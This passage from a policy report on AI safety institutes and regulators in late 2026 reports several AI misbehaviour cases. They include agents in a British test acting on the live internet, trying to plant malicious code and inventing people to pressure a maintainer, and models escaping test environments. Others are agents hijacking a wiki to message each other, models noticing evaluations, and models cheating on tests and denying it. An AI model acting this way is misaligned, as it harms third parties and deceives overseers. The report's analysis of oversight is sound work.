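| Does it test models before release? | Yes, from at least four companies | Yes, number of companies unknown |
| Can it demand access by law? | No | No |
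| Does it publish results? | Some | Some, including joint reports with Britain |
| Must anyone act on them? | No | No |

Britain's AI Security Institute says its technical staff includes former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, so it has roughly tripled since then. Instead of testing frontier models, some staff write software for other testers, study how chatbots influence people, or look for ways to supervise AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves).

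The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that have let it evaluate models before deployment, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. For some tests, it can also have the developer switch off its filters against misuse. Testers can measure what a model can do with the filters off and how well the company has protected it with them on.

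Both governments decide how much to publish. Since November 2024, the British institute's public list of its work has included separate evaluations of only six named models, although the institute has tested several times as many. Some of this secrecy is justified, but it prevents outsiders from judging most of the testing.

The American centre is harder to assess. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2026, and in November it had no permanent leader. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily worked with both it and the British institute to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In September 2026 President Donald Trump presented a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *CFR outlines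 priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six frontier developers have joined the pact and that the government may let the industry set up an organization to regulate itself.

American companies can therefore refuse a test, but refusing may be unwise. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and had begun to decide which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. These interventions show that the American government can influence a release, but not that it intervenes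 based on the centre's test results.

### Seven other institutes

The next table covers seven other countries. It leaves out staff and computing power because comparable figures for late 2026 are not available.

| Country | Start | Form | Documented work with other institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Office within a public agency for information technology | Took part in a joint test of AI agents, 2025 |
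| Singapore | May 2024 | Existing university centre with a new role | Led part of the same joint test |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a public research institute | The international network met in Seoul, July 2026 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government institute, with a research programme run by CIFAR | Partnership with the British institute, announced May 2024 |
| France | January 2025 | Federation of existing bodies without a legal entity of its own | Inria's partnership with the British institute, February 2024 |
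| India | Announced January 2025 | Network of universities and other research bodies | Unknown |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Government institute | Agreement with the British institute, May 2026 |

None of this amounts to a published pre-release test of a frontier model. Some of the institutes may have carried out such tests privately, and others may have chosen to work on standards or rely on partners. An agreement with the British institute lets a small country learn methods that would take years to develop, but it does not necessarily give that country the results of a particular test.

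France's institute, INESIA, has the most unusual structure. The general secretariat for defence and national security leads it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, and its member organizations do the testing. This let the government start quickly with experts it already employed. For example, the national measurement laboratory has staff who can design reliable tests, and the national cybersecurity agency has staff who understand how attackers work.

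The drawback is that INESIA can't employ people or sign contracts in its own name. A developer that wanted to share a model would need an agreement with one of the members or with the state. If two members needed the same specialist or computers, INESIA would have none of its own to provide. For the same reason, the institute's size is hard to measure. Counting everyone at Inria would greatly overstate it, and counting only INESIA's own employees would give zero. A better measure would be the working time that each member assigns to testing advanced models.

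The 2025 joint test of AI agents shows what smaller institutes can contribute. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Singapore's part tested two models as agents in nine languages. The organizers cared more about finding sound methods than about ranking the models, since few people had experience testing agents. An institute in Japan or Singapore can notice when a safeguard that works in English fails in a local language, which a larger British team might miss.

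### A test that went wrong

Some of the AI agents in a British evaluation in July 2026 acted against real people, so the evaluation is unusually well documented. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the set-up, the results and the institute's response.

The test depended on developers cooperating voluntarily with the institute. As a trusted partner, the institute could switch off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. It also gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to solve a task such as finding a protected piece of data. The exercise was not meant to decide whether a model was ready for release.

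In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The report's figures make it possible to break these down by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

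In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but said that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

The 21 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs the institute had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not succeed by the intended route. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the right instructions. It is unclear whether the agents always understood that they were dealing with real people.

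The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then searched the records of the whole exercise. They told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people affected. The institute published its report in August and planned an independent review by METR, an organization that tests AI models, although the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

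The institute also paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each test, and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. By then the institute had restricted part of its work for about two months.

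All of these decisions concerned the institute's own work. It continued to investigate the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its report mentions no order to either company and no change to either model. A regulator might have asked whether the companies could keep using the same models internally under similar conditions, but the institute could only share what it had learned.

It deserves some credit for publishing an account that makes it look bad. It admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The incident also shows that testers need to be able to contain the systems they test, especially after asking a company to remove some of its protections. This requirement is easy to miss when counting staff and money.

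The institute then tested for similar behaviour in simulations and reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. These tests are better evidence for comparing models than the July incident, because the testers were looking for the behaviour and no real project was at risk.

### Models, tools and joint tests

Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The number does not show how thorough the tests were.

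Between February and October 2026, the institute published about 40 posts on its work. Only four present a new evaluation of a single named model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the others describe methods, tools, agreements or comparisons of several models. The institute has published at least three joint evaluations with its American counterpart: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The two institutes thus kept cooperating through a change of government and a change of name on both sides.

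Repeated testing has been useful because results go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the institute judged that frontier models still struggled with realistic cyberattacks that required success at several stages, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. By spring 2026, less than six months later, two models had completed one of its multi-stage simulations from beginning to end, so a minister still relying on the December report would have underestimated what models could do.

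The institute also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. In 2026 it found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone with enough computing power. The institute doesn't need a company's consent to test an open model, but it can usually do so only once the model is public, and by then nobody can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

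Other organizations can use much of the AI Security Institute's software. Since 2024 the institute has released at least six tools for testers, including Inspect, which runs evaluations, and Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did during a long task. The institute says hundreds of users have contributed to Inspect. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than download counts would be, because people rarely improve software they do not use. The institute also organizes the Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had raised £27 million from public and private partners and chosen 60 research projects.

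### What changed because of a finding

Convincing evidence of influence includes a finding, a later change, and confirmation from whoever made the change. The best such evidence concerns safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported working with the British and American bodies to strengthen their models' safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the American centre had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company fixed them within one business day.

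Companies have a reason to publicize such cooperation because it makes them look responsible. But they also had to admit that their products had faults their own staff had missed or not yet fixed. This is about the closest the public record comes to showing that the institutes achieved something the companies would not have done alone. The companies might still have found the same weaknesses a little later.

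The British government makes broader claims. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing the ministry's annual report. Both claims are plausible, but neither source shows how many vulnerabilities were fixed before release.

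By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. The safeguards may well have become harder to break, but the institute's work with developers had not made any of these systems secure against a skilled team.

No institute's finding is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The British institute tested the model and published a worrying result that month. The result supports Anthropic's judgement, but Anthropic could test the model itself, and there is no sign that the British result caused the restriction. There is also no public evidence linking a finding by the American centre to the administration's request to restrict GPT-5.6.

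Influence on policy is even harder to establish. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states an intention to use the institute's findings in policy decisions. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister's office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026). The letter shows that the institute can reach the head of government directly, which many research bodies can't. It would count as influence if a later decision followed from the institute's evidence. So far, the clearest change in official practice is the one the institute made to its own tests after July.

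### Access that companies and governments can withdraw

The British institute can quickly lose access to new models. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a group of American organizations. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British until American authorities had tested them.

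A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners received the models. This concern is reasonable because the models can find weaknesses in software. British officials saw a wider shift towards protectionism among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Both explanations could be true.

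On 11 October, seventeen days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that developers could again give the British institute early access. The dispute was short and did not stop all of the institute's work on American models, since the institute published its test of GPT-6 Astra during that time. But a delay of two or three weeks can take up all the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

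Short testing periods also make dangerous behaviour easier to miss. If a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of independent runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.99ⁿ. For 43 runs, the number the British institute did on Mythos 5 in July, that chance is about 65 percent. Testers would need almost 300 runs to reduce it to 5 percent, and even more if the runs resemble each other, as real runs may.

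Test results also depend on how much computing power an agent may use on a task, which most tests limit. When the British institute raised the limit, its agents solved harder tasks and the frontier seemed to advance at a different speed. A quick test therefore shows only what a model can do with little computing power, and an attacker with more money or patience might get more out of it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says testers will also need deeper access as models become more sophisticated.

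### Models that notice the test

Tests of a model's behaviour are meant to predict how it will act in ordinary use, but they are less predictive if the model suspects it is being tested. Alignment evaluations check whether a model pursues the aims its developers and users intended. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

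In that 96 percent of cases, the model may have considered that it was being tested and then behaved as it would have anyway. Testers cannot easily tell whether it did so or was pretending. Careful driving during a driving test shows that a person can drive carefully, but not that they always will. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is similarly weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

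Models that suspect they are being tested can also appear more dangerous than they are. In July, the British institute could not be certain whether the agents that targeted real people took them for part of a fictional scenario. If they did, the test may have overstated the danger. It is hard to make a test environment realistic enough to avoid such doubts. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent into a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

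Tests of ability have a different weakness, because models may cheat on them. In July 2026 the institute checked five frontier models for cheating in its cyber tests and found that all five did it. Most did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). If an agent breaks the rules to reach the right answer, its score may overstate the skill being tested. Testers therefore have to read records of what the agents did, which takes far longer than counting correct answers. The cheating is a useful finding, since a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test might also take them in real work.

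### Models that have not been released

Testing a model just before release comes too late for some risks. Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, employees may let a model write software or run experiments with access to important systems, and it could behave badly before the pre-release test takes place.

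In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The British institute wrote in October that risks were now appearing earlier, during development. An institute could test unfinished models, but they change during training, so the results might no longer apply a few weeks later. It could also examine how a company supervises its internal models. The British institute has started to do this by testing frontier developers' monitoring systems, again with the developers' permission.

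A company may also decide never to release a model. An institute that receives models only before their release might then never see the most capable ones. It could ask for access, but the company would have even less reason to agree, because it would not be seeking customers or publicity for that model.

### Expertise without powers

Those who favour small expert bodies can point to how much the British institute has done with a little over 100 technical staff and about £60 million a year. Its reports and tools are available to governments that could not afford to develop them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective and note that it recruited strong technical people even though companies pay more. Engineers who have trained frontier models know what to ask companies for and can tell when an answer is incomplete. CEPA adds that hiring from leading laboratories helped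 the institute gain the companies' trust.

The lack of powers may have helped. A developer can show a partner a weakness without fear of a fine, and the two can start fixing it the same day. A regulator with a legal right to information might get only what the law requires. The AI Security Institute seems to accept this reasoning. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but wants to work out good practice with them that could later feed into technical standards.

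Critics answer that testing alone is not oversight, because oversight includes the power to require something of developers. If a developer released a model against the institute's advice, the institute could at most publish its objections, and it might hesitate to do so because it would need access to that developer's next model. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British policy. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a dangerous system.

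*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Supporters of the institute can accept that voluntary access may not last, and critics can accept that its tests are good. The two sides disagree mainly about what companies would do if the testers had legal powers behind them. Companies might become more secretive, or they might cooperate much as before because they want to sell their products in Britain. The government could reduce the risk of secrecy by giving the powers to a separate regulator and keeping the institute as a technical adviser, although companies would know that the two bodies talk to each other.

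The events of September only partly support the critics. The institute lost access because of a request from the American government, although the companies had been willing to cooperate. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British government proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. Such a law would help if a company refused access for commercial reasons. It would be much less certain to work if the American government told a company to keep its model in the United States, because the company would have to disobey one of the two governments or stay out of the British market.

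## What capacity regulators and standards bodies have

Before August 2026, the European Commission could examine a frontier model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its legal powers began in August.

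Legal oversight has to be counted separately from testing, because a single score for both would let a country's good laboratory make up for its missing legal powers, which doesn't happen in practice. A legal right to examine a model is of little use if nobody on the regulator's staff can judge it. A measure of a regulator's capacity should cover its staff, its powers and how often it has used them.

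### What the AI Act covers after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as the systems that companies build for particular uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and moved several of the Act's dates:

| Rules | Enforceable from | Main enforcer |
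|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026, with some marking duties from 2 December | AI Office and national authorities |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 | AI Office and national authorities |
| High-risk systems sold separately | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
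| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

The delay affects high-risk systems, such as some used in schools or critical infrastructure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that it does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Those powers, the part of the Act that matters most for the narrow count of safety capacity, therefore started on time.

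The new dates give high-risk systems a long transition. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market in December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a program to screen job applicants in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements, as long as nobody substantially modifies it.

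The same law strengthened the Commission's AI Office. According to Orrick, the office now also supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own models, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies on site and recover its costs if it finds a violation. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control and the courts, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

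The European Commission can demand information from AI developers, request access to a model for an evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. None of the testing institutes in the previous section has these powers. But the Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

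### Thirty-eight people for safety

The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Britain's institute has more than twice as many technical staff.

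According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. In the terms used for money, the posts were announced but not yet programmed. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, instead describes them as a team the EU was already rolling out. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

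The office also gets help from a panel of 60 independent experts, which supports the national authorities too, and from an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing and evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel. This channel could be more useful than several extra inspectors, since it may reveal problems that companies would leave out of their documents.

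### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. The compliance team had 34 people, about one for each company.

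OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations that summer. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests about the incidents, according to a summary of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

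A voluntary institute could have asked the same questions, but the companies could have refused to say more. The legal duty to report serious incidents also led to at least one filing, OpenAI's report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to send each other messages. The takeover happened in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

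The summer's incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If it doesn't, the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market but weak powers over models that companies are still testing, which may be more dangerous.

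As of early December 2026, no compulsory evaluation, corrective order, withdrawal or fine under the rules for models is publicly known. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since a regulator normally has to gather facts before it can punish anyone. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has nevertheless called the enforcement inadequate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organization that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

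More staff would not remove every obstacle to enforcement. Most of the developers the AI Office would have to fine are American, and when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Donald Trump threatened that Europe would pay a high price.

### Naming an authority and equipping it

EU member states had to name their own authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. The main ones are market surveillance authorities, which can act against unlawful products, and notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify products. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, nine states had designated both kinds by 17 June 2026. Another twelve had named one kind or drafted a law, and six had designated none. The twelve included France and Germany, which have two of Europe's larger AI strategies.

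The Commission's list of national contact points also shows a delay, with entries for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission may open an infringement procedure against a state that names no authority, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The postponement of the high-risk rules has given the late states more time.

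Even the count of nine may be too high. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as complete because a Danish law designated the Agency for Digital Government in August 2025. A year later, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and that people had no way to complain (B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)). The law may not cover the transparency rules that had just taken effect, or the newspaper may have overlooked the law.

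The twelve-country audit shows a similar gap between having an oversight body and preparing it for work. According to EUROSAI, every country that answered reported a dedicated body for overseeing AI regulation, but only five of ten had published guidelines. A ministry still preparing rules could count as a dedicated body. Of the eight EU members among the twelve, the June 2026 list shows only Italy and Lithuania as having designated both authorities under the AI Act.

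EUROSAI also warns of capacity constraints, but its evidence for them is thin. All six countries that answered a question about the Act expected difficulties. Only one mentioned hiring, saying that specialists in the Act expected higher salaries than the state paid. The others worried about other things, such as keeping up with the technology or waiting for EU guidance. Elsewhere in the audit, governments reported a shortage of AI experts, which makes hiring problems likely, but the audit did not count how many inspectors the authorities had or needed.

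The number of authorities a country names is a poor guide to how many of their staff understand AI. Ireland has named 15 market surveillance authorities and Cyprus has named one, which reflects how the two countries organize their administrations. Fifteen sector regulators may know more than a single authority about medical devices, banks and railways, but each might have only one person who understands AI.

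### China requires tests before launch

China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before the launch of any public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, as most chatbots could. The provider must carry out the assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose officials can ask for changes before they accept the filing.

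A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A second set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. A third set contains harmless questions to catch models that refuse everything, and the model may refuse at most 5 percent of these.

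Few other governments have given developers such precise thresholds. But the 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot writes, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can run a powerful model internally without filing anything.

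By the end of March 2025, the regulator had recorded 346 completed filings. It does not publish how many it refused or how many companies gave up, so readers can't judge from this number how strict the process is. During a campaign in spring 2025, officials reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that undressed people in photographs. The number of people who work on these checks is unknown.

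China's power to keep a service off the market counts as safety capacity in the narrow sense, because officials could use it against a dangerous model, but most of the tests they currently require do not. China could use its filing system to oversee dangerous capabilities by changing the test questions, which might be easier than creating such a power from scratch. It would also need testers who could do more than read a chatbot's answers.

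### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. It gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, which the British and American bodies lack. The science ministry enforces the act. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and have extra duties when they use AI for decisions that greatly affect people's lives or safety.

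Korea's law also requires developers of frontier models to assess and reduce risks and monitor incidents if training the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations and the model meets some further conditions. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks starting at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. A high threshold spares smaller firms, but it misses models that become dangerous through better training methods rather than more computing power.

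The ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, which would hardly influence a large developer. The ministry is not yet imposing fines because it promised a grace period of at least a year, and it said it would investigate only serious cases in the meantime. The absence of fines as of early December 2026 is therefore not evidence of how well companies comply. The number of enforcement staff at the ministry is unknown.

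### Britain relies on the regulators it has

Britain has no AI regulator. Since 2023, governments have asked existing authorities, such as those for communications, data protection, medicines and finance, to apply five common principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. In 2024 the government gave them £10 million to build their expertise. In July 2024 the government promised to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of November 2026 it had not introduced a dedicated bill.

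The existing regulators have real powers and some specialists. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has reported having about 60 AI experts. In November 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site £50,000 for not checking users' ages. The data protection authority investigated a chatbot that Snap had added to its messaging app, and closed the case in 2024 after Snap carried out a more thorough risk assessment at its own expense.

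Regulators can even use older laws to stop a leading AI service. In March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month until it had added information and controls for users. In January 2026 the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to investigate X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

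These cases all concern a service's effects on its users or on people who appear in its data and images. If a model could help somebody design a virus but handled personal data correctly, a data protection authority would have no obvious reason to stop it. No British regulator is responsible for frontier models as such, and Britain is not publicly known to have issued an order against a developer over a model's dangerous capabilities.

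### The United States has standards without duties

American federal policy relies mainly on voluntary standards. The risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, but it sets no maximum level of risk. A company that follows the framework should know who is responsible for an AI system, where the system could cause harm, and how to check whether it does.

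A voluntary framework can still acquire legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a possible defence in court if they have largely followed the federal framework. Insurers and customers can write contracts that require companies to follow it. Its effect then depends on what judges and customers ask for, and they have little reason to ask whether a model could escape human control.

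A White House executive order allows the government to evaluate models before deployment, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. This permission does not by itself oblige a company to hand over its model. But the administration has pressed developers to restrict releases, so the federal government has more influence than its AI legislation suggests. This influence is hard to count as regulatory capacity because the government has published no criteria for when officials will use it.

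The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, does have legal powers. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children. Both actions, like the British ones, aimed to protect consumers.

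Some senators want a dedicated AI regulator. Their September 2026 bill, which Congress has not passed, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day for companies, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

### What standards and test facilities add

Laws often require AI systems to be accurate, robust or safe without specifying how to measure this. Standards bodies set out the details in technical documents. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognized standard for high-risk AI is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without the standard, the company has to find its own way to prove that it complies, and the authority has to judge each proof separately.

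The EU postponed the AI Act's main high-risk rules by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, and they missed that deadline. Orrick calls the standards a major problem in carrying out the Act and one cause of the delay. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* likewise describes the postponement as a way to have the necessary standards in place first. Standards work, which appears only in the broad count, can therefore determine when a regulator's powers begin.

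Canada funded standards work through its AI strategy. The Standards Council of Canada mostly leaves writing standards to organizations it accredits, and it also checks whether certification companies are competent. One standard these companies can use is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. A certificate shows that the certified organization has procedures for finding and handling risks, but it does not show how a particular model behaves.

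Canada also had no law that gave such certificates legal force. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The standards programme could therefore help willing companies and prepare for a future law, but officials could not use it to stop a company that would not cooperate.

The EU-funded test facilities also let manufacturers decide whether to bring a product and what to do about the result. The facilities would add more to oversight if a market surveillance authority could send them a suspicious product and base an order on their findings. National regulatory sandboxes come closer to this arrangement because companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision, but the EU has postponed the deadline for setting them up to August 2027 (EEAS).

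A standard counts as safety capacity in the narrow sense when it describes how to test an advanced model for serious dangers or how to control those dangers, and someone with authority uses it to decide what a developer may do. A method for measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would meet the first condition, and it would meet the second if a regulator could order changes because of a bad score. China's standard comes close to meeting the second condition but largely fails the first, and the American framework meets neither.

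The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models probably comes closest to both. Its safety and security chapter describes how developers should assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the AI Office can judge signatories by it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. But the code lets companies set many of the thresholds themselves, which makes it harder for the AI Office to show that a company has failed to comply.

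### How much enforcement there has been

The table shows the five arrangements as of early December 2026, or the last date with public figures. Many staff numbers are unknown because governments rarely separate AI supervision from an authority's other work.

| | Staff | Strongest relevant power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, including 38 in safety (July 2026) | Withdraw a model; fine up to 3% of turnover | Requests to more than 30 companies; no known orders or fines under the model rules |
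| China | Unknown | Keep a public service off the market | 346 completed filings by March 2025; refusals unpublished |
| South Korea | Unknown | Order a company to stop a violation | No fines during the grace period, which lasts until at least January 2027 |
| UK | About 60 AI experts at Ofcom; total unknown | Orders and fines under other laws | Cases about privacy and online safety; no known order over a model's dangerous capabilities |
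| US, federal | Unknown | Orders under consumer law | FTC information orders to seven companies in 2025; no federal law on frontier models to enforce |

Counts of orders and fines are an imperfect measure, because a regulator that every company obeyed would have none to report. They are more useful alongside evidence of what companies changed. China has used its powers the most so far, but mainly on content. The EU has the broadest powers over dangerous models but has so far only asked questions.

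### Whether rules need a large staff

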